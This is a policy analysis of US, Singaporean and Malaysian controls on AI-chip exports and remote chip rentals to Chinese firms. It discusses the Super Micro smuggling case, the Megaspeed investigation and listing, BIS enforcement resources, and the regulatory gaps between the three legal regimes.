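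The figures for fines come from Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS. In his July 2026 testimony to a House committee, *FY27 BIS Budget*, he presented the increase as a sign of tougher enforcement. The Commerce Department later called it an 18-fold increase over the Biden administration, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. However, Kessler's figures compare 2025 with a single year of low fines. BIS imposed its largest fine ever, $300 million against the disk-drive maker Seagate, in 2023, when Biden was president.

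None of the three large settlements that Kessler named involved a data center in Southeast Asia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026) describes all three settlements. Applied Materials, a US maker of chipmaking machines, agreed to pay $252 million for shipping $126 million of equipment through its Korean subsidiary to a listed Chinese company. Cadence, which sells chip-design software, was fined $95 million over exports to Chinese groups that develop supercomputers for the military. The German company Bosch agreed to pay about $36 million for supplying Huawei with sensors and software.

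Two of these fines are relevant to server makers deciding whether to report old sales. Applied Materials paid twice the value of its goods, the legal maximum, while Bosch, which reported itself and cooperated, paid half the value of its goods. A server maker that had sold $100 million worth of servers without a required license would owe $200 million at the first rate and $50 million at the second. Other facts also affect the size of a fine, so another company that reports itself may not get Bosch's rate.

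### Money and staff

*BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*, a trade lawyer's summary (Torres, 2026), reports that Congress gave BIS $235 million for fiscal year 2026 and that the administration requested $450 million for 2027. According to Kessler, BIS's enforcement unit has 299 positions and receives $122 million of the 2026 money. That sum is about a quarter of the value of the servers that one group of smugglers allegedly sent to China in a few weeks of 2025. The administration wants to increase the unit's budget to $301 million and its staff to 669.

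BIS had 25 enforcement officials stationed abroad in July 2026 and wanted 65. Kessler gave no separate figure for Southeast Asia. Even if all 25 worked in Malaysia, each would have to watch nearly five of the country's 117 approved data center projects. Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) reported that BIS had 12 export control officers overseas in June 2025 and was seeking 30. If both counts include the same kinds of job, the number roughly doubled in about a year.

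Kessler told the committee that BIS's enforcement resources were "spread too thin" and that its officials had more cases and leads than they could handle. He was asking for money and so had reason to stress the shortage, but the figures support his claim. BIS's request, which includes 38 more positions for its licensing unit, came months before the November 2026 rule added license applications from data centers and monthly reports on chip shipments to its workload.

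### The Super Micro case

The largest US chip-smuggling prosecution since the controls began in 2022 involves people who worked with Super Micro, a California server maker. According to the Justice Department's March 2026 press release *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the company's Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker.

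Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang told executives of a Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. The servers often went from the United States to Super Micro's site in Taiwan and then to Company-1. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, but they have not given a total.

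This rush came just before the AI Diffusion Rule would have required licenses for Southeast Asia. Business Standard's *US charges Super Micro co-founder with smuggling AI chips to China* quotes a January 2025 message in which Liaw allegedly wrote, "We need to speed these up before May 13!" On May 13, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Sellers could therefore keep shipping to Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand without a license, and the alleged crime depended on the servers actually being bound for China.

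If each server held eight B200s and cost about $500,000, a plausible price, $2.5 billion would have bought 5,000 servers containing 40,000 chips, equivalent to about 92,000 H100s. Data centers in Johor and Batam whose tenants are probably Chinese added about 70,000 H100-equivalents a month in 2026. Even if every server that Company-1 bought reached China, the scheme would have supplied less computing power than these data centers added in six weeks, and Chinese firms could rent that capacity legally.

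The alleged cover-up shows how smugglers can get past checks made after shipment. Super Micro's staff audited Company-1's purchases in August 2025, after the real servers had gone to China. According to prosecutors, the defendants had filled the storage sites with thousands of nonworking replicas. Before a later Commerce Department inspection, a surveillance camera recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to remove labels and serial numbers, which they put on the replicas and their boxes.

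Serial numbers and box counts are weak evidence if a smuggler can move the labels. An inspector could turn on a random sample of machines and read the identity stored in each chip, which a replica would not have. But this would not help with rentals, because it would not show who is using the servers.

Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. According to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), the staged inspection took place in December 2025, and Sun was accused of lying to the Commerce officer who carried it out. The charges against Liaw and Chang remain allegations, and Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced them. The export control charge carries up to 20 years in prison. Super Micro is not a defendant. In *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement*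 (2026), the company said it had put the two employees on leave and ended its relationship with Sun.

Like Singapore's fraud case against the Aperia executives, this prosecution relies on false statements about who would receive the servers. US prosecutors must also prove that the servers went to China, which Singapore's prosecutors do not have to do.

### Megaspeed: the US inquiry

Megaspeed is a harder case because much of its known business was legal. The company split off from a Chinese gaming group in 2023 and says it is based in Singapore. It put Nvidia chips in data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia, and customers in China apparently used them remotely. By November 2025 it had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware through affiliates, according to Bloomberg figures in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. Bloomberg called it the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in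 Southeast Asia.

US officials have had two possible grounds for action against Megaspeed. The first is diversion, because the company may have sent chips on to China. The second is that its ultimate parent may have had its headquarters in China, which would make Megaspeed a covered company whose suppliers have needed licenses since 2023. The public allegations mostly concern diversion. Hindustan Times' *Scott Bessent blames Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department for delay* reports that Megaspeed denies the allegations and calls itself a "compliant and legal company."

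The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 after its monitoring flagged suspicious activity. That September, a BIS officer visited Megaspeed's data center in Malaysia. According to an Arabic summary of New York Times reporting, *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا* ("The Megaspeed puzzle: has China found a secret route to Nvidia's chips?"), some of the Nvidia equipment was still in its original boxes, and US officials worried that the company could ship it elsewhere once the inspector left. They also suspected that some chips had already gone to China, but they had no conclusive evidence.

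Unopened server boxes could mean planned smuggling or just a construction delay, since data centers often receive servers before the power and cooling are ready. A second, unannounced visit would help to distinguish the two.

In May 2025, Commerce asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. That month, BIS agents and Singapore police carried out a check at Megaspeed in Singapore and interviewed Alice Huang, whom the US departments describe as its chief executive at the time. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation, but neither department has said when.

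Nvidia's list is a private company decision, so it did not bind other sellers of Nvidia chips. Chris McGuire, a China technology expert at the Council on Foreign Relations, says Megaspeed kept buying chips after June 2025. RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), from a partisan conservative site, reports that McGuire also asked whether the ban covered Megaspeed's subsidiaries, and that Commerce had not answered. An Entity List designation would have applied to every seller of items under the EAR.

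The handover to Justice is disputed. IBTimes UK's *Scott Bessent Reportedly Presses Lutnick Over Nvidia Customer as Trump Officials Clash* summarizes New York Times reporting that the handover followed a contact between Nvidia's top lawyer and Commerce officials, and that Justice later asked Commerce to pause its work. In the Associated Press's *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026), a person familiar with BIS's investigation denied that Nvidia had intervened. Prosecutors often ask an agency to hold back while they build a criminal case, so the request alone is not evidence of favoritism.

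In December 2025, Megaspeed said that inspections by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had found no evidence of illicit transfers. BIS and the ministry have not publicly confirmed this. By mid-November 2026, the Justice Department had announced no charges against the company or Alice Huang, who Megaspeed says left in August 2025. The company also says it has hired a US law firm to review its compliance and inventory its chips.

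### Megaspeed: Singapore and Malaysia

Singapore began its own investigation in February 2025. The digital development minister, Josephine Teo, said Singapore learned only around June that BIS was also interested in Megaspeed, because BIS wanted to carry out post-shipment checks. Her statement is hard to reconcile with the New York Times account that US officials shared their concerns with Singapore and Malaysia after the September 2024 visit. Both could be true if the warning went to a different Singapore agency or did not describe a formal investigation.

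Singapore is investigating possible false declarations about servers that Megaspeed exported through Singapore to Malaysia. The authorities suspect that some then went elsewhere. To prove this, investigators need to know which servers the company bought and where each one went. They asked Super Micro, which they believe supplied some of the servers, but received very little information. Teo said Singapore had told its US counterparts about the difficulty. Two people familiar with the case told reporters that US agencies also gave limited cooperation, according to RedState.

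Teo declined to guess at the US agencies' reasons, but CNA quotes her as saying that law enforcement agencies "often have reasons" for withholding information. For much of this period, US investigators were looking into both Megaspeed and the people around Super Micro. That may have limited what they were willing to share, though neither government has given this explanation.

Singapore held Alice Huang's passport for eight months while it sought help from the United States. The police concluded that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role in Megaspeed. Singapore later gave her a stern warning, a formal rebuke that police can issue instead of prosecuting, and barred her from returning. The investigation of Megaspeed continues.

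Malaysia began its inquiry much later. On November 10, 2026, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said his ministry had not opened an investigation into Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, and had no evidence that the company had broken Malaysian law. Three days later, the ministry announced that it was working with customs to find out whether Speedmatrix had re-exported any of its chips.

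The answer may not settle whether there was an offense, because an export before Malaysia's July 2025 directive on AI chips may not have needed a permit.

The investigation also does not cover Speedmatrix's reported use of chips that stayed in Malaysia. The New York Times reported that the company ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Johor data center belonging to the Malaysian group YTL. According to The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, YTL Power called reports that its data centers had helped transfer Nvidia chips to Chinese customers "completely untrue." It said it supplied space, power, cooling and connectivity, in compliance with Malaysian law and US controls. Even if YTL is right, Alibaba could have used the chips remotely without anyone transferring them.

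### How Washington turned to rentals

BIS's enforcement staff began to examine chip rentals systematically in August 2026, after the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3. According to Stanciuc, they were drawing up one list of countries with black markets that move restricted Nvidia chips into China and another of countries where Chinese firms used the chips remotely. Remote use was legal, and investigators do not usually map legal business, so the second list suggests that BIS was considering a change in the rules. Yet Commerce had already shelved several draft rules, including one to restrict sales to Malaysia and Thailand because of diversion.

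In early November, Nvidia set its own limit, telling data center operators that 51 percent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware. This resembles the 50 percent test that BIS announced later that month, but it is much looser than the rule's main limit. An operator with 100,000 B200s could have rented 49,000 of them to Chinese firms, or about 1.8 billion TPP. That is 147 times the 12 million that now triggers a US license requirement. If "business" means revenue, Chinese firms' share of the chips could have been higher still, since an operator may charge some customers more than others.

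By then, cabinet members were arguing over Megaspeed. Other US officials had pressed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to act against the company since autumn 2025, Axios reported. Kessler reportedly told them that the decision was Lutnick's. On November 5, in the White House Situation Room, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly asked Lutnick why Megaspeed was not on the Entity List. A Commerce spokesperson denied the conversation took place. On November 13, Bessent complained on television that Treasury, State, the Pentagon and the US Trade Representative had favored a listing for months, but "Commerce has the pen."

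Under the EAR, an interagency committee adds companies to the Entity List by majority vote, so Commerce does not control the decision alone. Commerce chairs the committee, and the other regular members are State, Defense and Energy. Treasury takes part when appropriate, and the Trade Representative has no seat. State, Defense and Treasury would therefore have had a majority of three votes out of five if Treasury took part, but State and Defense would have had only two out of four if it did not. It is unclear whether the committee voted on Megaspeed in those months.

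Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on November 12, after scrutiny of his ties to Alice Huang, and the news brought Megaspeed to wide public attention. Four days later, BIS released the rule on remote access. The rule rewrites several parts of the EAR, so officials had probably been working on it for longer than that. The scandal therefore explains the rule's timing better than its content.

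The rule's label names Treasury and the National Security Council as its writers, which is unusual. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips through overseas data centres*. Together with Bessent's complaint, the label suggests that Treasury had taken over a matter it thought Commerce was handling too slowly. The label also let Commerce distance itself from a rule that was bound to anger Beijing.

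President Trump left for Asia on the day of the announcement, expecting to meet Chinese leader Xi Jinping for the third time that year. Asked about the dispute, he said he understood both sides and that the United States was "having a very good relationship with China right now," Global News reports. He also said Lutnick "might have delayed" the listing because acting sooner could have caused a "blow-up with China," according to Hindustan Times' *Trump addresses Bessent-Lutnick rift amid Nvidia-China chip row*. China's foreign ministry called the new rule economic coercion and promised measures to protect China's interests.

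### The seven companies listed on November 23

A week after the rule, BIS put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List. It cited a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved" in diverting advanced chips to unauthorized users, as The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist* reports. BIS did not say which chips it meant or who would have received them.

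| Company | Country under which BIS listed it | Link to Megaspeed |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed International Pte Ltd | Singapore | The cloud company itself |
| Swiftdata Pte Ltd | Singapore | Its parent |
| Apex Enterprise Solutions (Singapore) Pte Ltd | Singapore | An Alibaba subsidiary that lent money to Speedmatrix |
| Speedmatrix Sdn Bhd | Malaysia | Subsidiary |
| MSFusion Sdn Bhd | Malaysia | Subsidiary in 2024; a Cayman Islands company owned it by 2026 |
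| PT Megaspeed International | Malaysia | Subsidiary, Indonesian according to The Business Times |
| Megaspeed (Thailand) Co Ltd | Thailand | Subsidiary |

Malaysia says that only two of the three companies listed as Malaysian actually are. Its trade ministry says government records show that PT Megaspeed International is not a Malaysian company and neither runs a data center in the country nor rents space in one. The company's name is consistent with this, since "PT" marks an Indonesian limited company and "Sdn Bhd" a Malaysian one. The mistake probably matters little to sellers, who screen customers mainly by name, but Malaysia has more reason to care because BIS now considers a government's record when it reviews license applications from that country.

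Alibaba objects to the listing of Apex, saying that Apex has never diverted restricted chips and that it will "seek all legal avenues" to protect its rights, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Apex lent money to Speedmatrix, a Malaysian company, in 2024, and the Financial Times reported that Speedmatrix pledged its entire business as collateral. Corporate filings value Speedmatrix's assets in December 2024 at roughly 8.8 billion ringgit ($2.14 billion).

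A loan secured on chips falls between renting and owning them. If Speedmatrix had failed to repay, Apex, a covered company, could have claimed the servers and become the owner of controlled chips in Malaysia. That would probably have been an in-country transfer requiring a license. As long as Speedmatrix kept paying, no such transfer took place. BIS did not have to resolve how the loan should be treated to list Apex, because it can list a company over a risk.

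The listing adds less than it would have a month earlier, because since November 19 sellers have needed a license to send controlled chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand or Indonesia, whether or not the buyer is listed. For the seven companies, BIS will now presume denial instead of reviewing each application on its merits. The listing also requires a license for everything else subject to the EAR, including many spare parts. Goods already on their way had 30 days to arrive under the old terms.

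McGuire argues that the listing has "zero effect" because BIS did not apply a special version of the foreign direct product rule to Megaspeed. HeadTopics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026), a German news summary, explains his concern that the company could still get foreign-made chips unless the EAR covers them for another reason. The EAR does cover most controlled chips, since its separate provision for AI chips already applied to those made in Taiwan with US technology. The new destination license would also make little sense if it left them out. McGuire's criticism therefore seems stronger for less powerful chips and other foreign-made equipment than for the B200s that Megaspeed's customers would want most.

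BIS also named Megaspeed's subsidiaries individually, so it did not have to rely on its suspended rule extending a listing to affiliates. If that rule is not in force, the listing might not cover any new subsidiary that Megaspeed sets up.

### Why was enforcement slow?

BIS brought no public cases over ordinary rentals because the law was unclear. Its 2009 opinion treated renting as outside the EAR, and in August 2026 its enforcement staff were still studying the practice, which they could not punish. But the law does not explain the delay over Megaspeed. BIS can list a company as a national security risk without proving a violation, as it did with Megaspeed in November. The published evidence of risk, such as the boxed equipment from 2024, was already old by then.

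A shortage of staff explains more of BIS's inaction. With 25 officials abroad, BIS could not often revisit a warehouse or trace thousands of servers across three countries. The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes the agency as "relatively inactive" for most of the administration's first year and a half and points to staff turnover and a long government shutdown. Still, adding a company to the Entity List takes far less work than a criminal investigation. BIS had already inspected Megaspeed, and several other agencies were asking for the listing. Secrecy was not a strong reason to wait either, since agents had interviewed the company's chief executive in June 2025.

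Trade diplomacy fits the timing best. BIS stopped adding to the Entity List in October 2025, around the time Trump and Xi agreed on a trade truce, and suspended its affiliates rule the following month. The New York Times called the pause in additions the longest in 18 years. The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal* cites a June 2026 Reuters report that the administration was holding off on listing DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to avoid tension with Beijing. A pause that affected so many companies is unlikely to have been mainly about Megaspeed. Trump's account of Lutnick's motive also supports this explanation, though he said only that Lutnick "might have" delayed. Commerce has not given a reason.

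Diplomacy is only part of the explanation, because the administration was willing to offend China in other ways. During the truce, BIS fined Applied Materials and Bosch over sales to Chinese companies, and prosecutors charged Liaw, Chang and Sun. But those cases punished suppliers and intermediaries, while an Entity List addition names the Chinese company or its partner as a threat, so Beijing may well have cared more about the list.

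The evidence for industry pressure is thinner and more disputed. Nvidia's lawyer reportedly contacted investigators before Commerce lost the lead in the case, but a person familiar with the investigation denies any intervention. The New York Times also reported that Lutnick tried to weaken limits on chip sales to China. It further reported that the operator of a planned Malaysian data center is a client of Cantor Fitzgerald, the financial firm Lutnick used to lead and his sons now run. The data center is expected to serve a Chinese technology company, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*, which summarizes the New York Times report. This business connection could give someone a motive, but it does not show that any decision was affected.

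The evidence from Nvidia's conduct is also mixed. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months before BIS listed the company, which would be odd if it were trying to protect that customer. But it had a much larger interest in remaining free to sell to data centers with Chinese tenants, and a delay in new rules served that interest whether or not Nvidia asked for one. In November, Democrats in the House of Representatives opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia influenced Commerce's handling of the case. Messages between the company and the department would be better evidence of influence than the order of events.

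## Which transactions fall between the three sets of rules?

When a Chinese company rents AI chips in Johor, usually only US law requires permission. If the rental stays below the US limits, no government's permission is needed. But US and Malaysian officials both control the movement of servers from Johor to China.

The six cases below all take place in December 2026. The customer is a Beijing company building a chatbot, so the exception for recommender systems does not apply and nobody suspects a link to weapons of mass destruction. Nobody lies to a supplier or to customs. In the Johor rentals, the operator already had the chips when the US rule took effect on November 19 but signs the contract afterwards, so the 90-day grace period does not apply.

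### Six cases under three laws

| Case | US law | Singapore law | Malaysian law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The Beijing company's Singapore subsidiary buys 1,000 H200s for Johor (15.8 million TPP) | License, with a presumption of denial | No permit if the servers go straight from Taiwan to Johor; perhaps an export permit if they pass through Singapore | No permit |
| 2. A Malaysian-owned cloud rents 600 B200s to the Beijing company (21.6 million TPP) | End-use license, and possibly a destination license | No permit | No permit |
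| 3a. It rents only 300 B200s (10.8 million TPP) out of 2,000 | No license | No permit | No permit |
| 3b. It rents 300 B200s out of 500 | Perhaps a license, on BIS's reading of the 2023 rule | No permit | No permit |
| 4. B200 servers move from Johor to Shenzhen | License, with a presumption of denial | No permit, unless they pass through Singapore | Permit according to the trade ministry's press statement; on the directive's wording, perhaps not even notice |
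| 5. A US-owned cloud in Johor rents 1,000 B200s to the Beijing company (36 million TPP) | End-use license | No permit | No permit |
| 6. A data center in Virginia rents it the same 1,000 B200s | No license | No permit | No permit |

Three US requirements probably apply to the H200 purchase. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) notes that the older license requirement for companies headquartered in China continues alongside the new ones. The purchase also needs a destination license for Malaysia, and 1,000 H200s exceed the new limit of 12 million TPP. The supplier would turn away an honest buyer. Singapore's export law would apply only if the servers passed through the country, and Malaysian customs would record an ordinary import.

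The 300-chip rentals give the strangest results, because the Beijing company can do the same work with 300 B200s from either operator, but only one rental fails BIS's 50 percent test under the 2023 rule. The company uses 15 percent of one operator's chips, which passes, and 60 percent of the other's, which fails. If the smaller operator bought another 100 B200s for local customers, the Beijing company's share would drop to exactly 50 percent and the operator would pass.

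The test also covers a data center's exclusive remote user, so the larger operator could fail it if the Beijing company is its only customer. If 1,700 of the operator's 2,000 chips were idle, the Beijing company would use only 15 percent of the total but would still be the exclusive remote user. BIS could treat the 300 chips as needing a license on that ground, though it has not explained how it would count idle chips.

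The 60 percent case raises another problem because the chips were already in Johor when the customer signed up. The 2023 rule applies to someone who exports, re-exports or transfers chips, and the original supplier did not know about the customer. Under the new limit, BIS calls a switch to a prohibited use an in-country transfer. If it applies the same reasoning to the 50 percent test, the operator would need the license, but it is unclear whether it does.

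The US-owned cloud's rental is probably the easiest one in Johor for BIS to police, because the parent company has staff, money and records in the United States. US investigators can demand documents there without asking Malaysia for help.

If the same company rented the Beijing customer the same 1,000 chips in Virginia, it would need no license, although the customer would have access to three times the limit. According to National Law Review, the November rule also removed the US control on unpublished model weights, which BIS had never enforced. The customer could therefore copy its finished model to China without a license under that control. This gap results from BIS's decision to regulate rentals through its power over exports and in-country transfers, and has nothing to do with Singapore or Malaysia.

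US authorities can reach a US operator more easily than a foreign one, by seizing its records or ordering it to stop serving a customer, which is one possible defense of the gap. But investigators would first have to learn that a rental existed, and the rule doesn't require US operators to check or report their Chinese customers.

### What would Singapore and Malaysia have to change?

If Singapore and Malaysia adopted the US list of controlled chips as a first step toward the US approach, any shipment of B200s out of either country would need a permit. This would settle the dispute over what Malaysia's directive covers and let Singapore Customs stop a truthfully declared shipment, but it would not change how the rules treat any of the rentals in the table.

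Neither country has taken that step in full, partly because there is no international agreement on AI chips. Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries*, a commentary on the first round of US controls in October 2022, predicted that their long-term effect would depend greatly on whether the EU, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan adopted similar ones. The Wassenaar Arrangement, from which Singapore takes much of its control list, decides by consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block any addition.

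Malaysia has come closer to the US list. The directive from Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (2025) uses the codes 3U090 and 4U090, which are the US entry numbers 3A090 and 4A090 with one letter changed. Under the directive, anyone who falsely declares items under these codes or gets around the permit requirement may face action under the Strategic Trade Act.

The next step would be for Malaysia and Singapore to control what people do with chips inside their borders. The long title of the bill that became Malaysia's act, published by the Parliament of Malaysia, refers to control over "export, transhipment, transit and brokering" and activities that help make weapons of mass destruction, none of which includes renting out a server. Both countries would need a provision like the US one that treats a change of use as a transfer, or a licensing system for data centers that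 covers their customers.

Even then, Singapore and Malaysia would have no grounds to refuse the Beijing company unless they also judged customers by where they are headquartered. Their laws apply to goods and people within their territory, so they treat a Beijing group's Singapore subsidiary like any other Singapore company, while US law treats it as Chinese.

Singapore would find this last change the hardest to accept. In February 2025 its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told Parliament that Singapore had to "say the same thing in Beijing and Washington" (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's Oral Reply to Supplementary Question*, 2025). A license requirement for customers with Chinese parent companies would be hard to reconcile with that policy. Singapore could instead limit large rentals by all foreign customers, but that would also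 affect Japanese and American companies, which the US government does not want to restrict.

With all three changes, the rental of 600 B200s would need local permission as well as a US license. The lack of a common chip list therefore explains much of the difficulty with smuggling but little of that with rentals. The 300 chips out of 2,000 and the chips in Virginia would remain unregulated, because US law does not restrict them either.

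### Why can't one government see the whole transaction?

The records of a single rental may be in four or five places. For the 600 B200s, the server maker in Taiwan or California has the original order, and Malaysian customs has the import declaration. The operator in Johor has the rental contract and the login records. The customer may pay through a Singapore affiliate, and the documents that prove who owns it may be in China.

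Malaysian officials are best placed to demand the contract, but no Malaysian offense gives them a reason to. The operator may have broken a BIS rule, but BIS can't compel a Malaysian company to hand over its files. Confidentiality clauses make the operator less likely to volunteer them. Malaysia's planned disclosure law could give its officials the information, though they would still have no violation to prosecute.

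The governments also depend on each other for information when chips move between countries. On November 24, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said the country did not have full information on where chips sold through it ended up. It had asked Washington for some, but "not all of it was forthcoming" (The Straits Times, *S'pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*). Three days later, Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong said Singapore needed evidence from abroad because "we can't do investigations in other countries" (The Straits Times, *Singapore has not confirmed reports of Nvidia shipment halts*, 2026).

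US prosecutors also have reasons to withhold evidence, since sharing a file can expose a witness or warn a suspect. So one government may wait for proof that another is holding back until it finishes its own case. Faster exchange of records would help with diversion, but much less with the 600-chip rental, where Singapore and Malaysia have no offense to prove.

### Different interests

The countries also have different amounts to lose. According to The Straits Times' *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*, Wong said on November 17 that Singapore could manage the effect on transshipment and cared more about the chips its own companies and data centers use. Singapore therefore has a strong reason to help Washington police trade that never enters the country, if doing so protects its access to chips for local use.

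Malaysia's position is harder, because it hosts the servers and relies on data centers for much of its new investment. According to The Straits Times, its second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, has said that the large cloud companies there are mostly Western and use the capacity mainly for their own needs. If he is right, Malaysia could lose its Chinese tenants and keep most of the industry. But analysts who track Chinese use say most of it is at a few very large sites in Johor, and the owners of those sites would lose far more than one would expect from the national figures.

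The United States has commercial interests too. It wants Chinese companies to have less computing power, but it also wants US cloud companies to sell more of it. The rule exempts US-owned operators and data centers in the United States, so a Malaysian competitor could reasonably suspect that it is partly trade policy. BIS can correctly answer that it is better able to supervise US companies, but it has not required any additional supervision of their data centers at home.

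### How Washington tries to reach across the border

BIS can control new chips without Malaysia's agreement by licensing the shipment and requiring the seller to find out who will use the hardware. This partly solves the problem of confidentiality. Malaysian law does not require an operator to reveal its tenants, but an operator that refuses may not get its next order of B200s. The operator can ask its tenants to waive confidentiality or find other tenants.

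The effect extends well beyond data centers. The Business Times' *The opportunity for Singapore in tighter export controls*, a commentary for companies, notes that a Singapore buyer must now tell its supplier where the products will go and who will use them, which it may not know. Private companies therefore collect information that Singapore and Malaysia do not require.

In the November rule, BIS also threatened countries that "tolerate evasion" with import restrictions, new license requirements for chips and a lower export status. It could put people and companies involved in evasion on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them.

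BIS did not define what counts as tolerating evasion. A government that turned away US inspectors would presumably qualify. Singapore and Malaysia are in a different position, since both investigate false declarations but neither bans ordinary rentals. If BIS treated the lack of a ban as tolerance, it would penalize a country for not passing a law that the United States has not passed for its own data centers.

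The threatened penalties differ in weight:

- New license requirements for chips have already arrived in Singapore and Malaysia. This threat matters more to countries that might take over their Chinese customers, because the Commerce Secretary can add them to the list of five.
- A lower export status could make it slower to buy many other US products. Singapore has more to lose than Malaysia, because it belongs to a small group, A:6, that can receive some sensitive items without individual licenses. In 2021 BIS moved Cambodia into Country Group D:5 after the State Department imposed an arms embargo. The same step against Malaysia would turn every company headquartered there into a covered company, a consequence so drastic that it is hard to imagine over chip rentals.
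- Import restrictions could reduce Malaysia's sales of goods such as palm oil and rubber gloves. Malay Mail's *Johari* (2026) puts Malaysia's exports to the United States at about RM233 billion in 2025. An extra tariff of one percentage point on all of them would come to about RM2.3 billion a year, if trade did not fall.

BIS has not named the law it would use to restrict imports. After the Supreme Court ruled against the president's emergency tariffs in February 2026, the White House turned to other trade laws and opened investigations into 16 trading partners, including Malaysia, according to The Nation's *Malaysia says US trade pact no longer applies after tariff ruling* (2026). Those investigations cover unreasonable or discriminatory foreign practices that burden US commerce, and a chip rental in Johor would not easily fit that description. A separate law lets the president restrict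 imports that threaten national security, after an investigation by BIS.

US negotiators may not have to carry out the threat. Free Malaysia Today's *Kadar tarif* (2026) reports that Malaysia's tariff talks with Washington will continue into the first quarter of 2027. The talks will therefore be under way on February 17, when existing data centers above the limit need US licenses. Malaysian officials will know that a dispute over chips could affect the tariff, even if no negotiator mentions it.

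An earlier threat of this kind worked on China but not on Russia. In October 2022, BIS announced that it would consider adding companies to the Entity List if their government prevented US officials from checking how they used US goods. Within about two months, it had removed some two dozen Chinese companies from a list of unverified buyers after Beijing allowed checks. It moved nine Russian companies to the Entity List because Moscow did not. But Beijing only had to let inspectors visit, while Malaysia would have to stop a legal business in which its own companies have invested heavily.

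### Formal cooperation and the Dutch and Japanese precedent

Wong said Singapore was working out a mechanism "where America can do its own enforcement", with Singapore sharing information and allowing checks on its territory. It allowed such a check in June 2025, when BIS officers inspected Megaspeed. Singapore's consent lets US officials work there without Singapore having to enforce a foreign law.

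Wong also said that Singapore knows exactly how the chips in its own data centers are deployed. That knowledge would help a US inspector count servers. To check a rental, the inspector would also need customer contracts and ownership records, which no Singapore law obliges an operator to show BIS. Gan said on November 27 that the government was reviewing how to strengthen its regulations and monitoring, so this may change.

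Controls on chipmaking equipment are the best-known precedent for going further. After imposing its own controls in October 2022, the US asked the Netherlands and Japan to restrict the machines their companies sold to China. Japan began requiring licenses for 23 types of equipment in July 2023. In September, the Netherlands began requiring them for ASML's more advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto chips. Both governments acted under their own laws, and neither named China as the target.

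In return, the Netherlands and Japan got an exemption from new US controls. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) claimed authority over more foreign-made chipmaking equipment in its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), but it exempted shipments from 33 countries, including those two. Singapore and Malaysia, where foreign equipment makers have factories, were not among them. A few months earlier, the Dutch government had regained licensing decisions over two older ASML machines by extending its own license requirement to them, under a rule close to the American one. ASML then began applying to The Hague instead of Washington for those licenses.

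Singapore or Malaysia could try a similar exchange. Each could add AI chips to its control list, require data centers to record their large customers, and ask BIS to exempt operators that the country's officials had approved. The United Arab Emirates already has something like this exemption for preapproved entities.

The comparison with the Netherlands and Japan is limited. Washington needed their help because they make machines that China could not easily get elsewhere, whereas Singapore and Malaysia mostly buy and host chips that Washington can withhold by itself. Dutch and Japanese officials also only had to license exports, which their laws already allowed. The harder dispute came later, over whether ASML should keep servicing machines already in China. That dispute is closer to the one in Johor, which is about control after delivery.

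Malaysia's trade agreement with the United States would be a broader formal commitment, since it would align Malaysia with all US export controls in force. The benefit to Malaysia is vague. Under Article 5.2, published by MITI, the United States "may take such cooperation into account" when it administers its own export controls. The Dutch and Japanese exemption applies automatically to the countries on the list, while this clause would leave BIS free to refuse every application from Johor.

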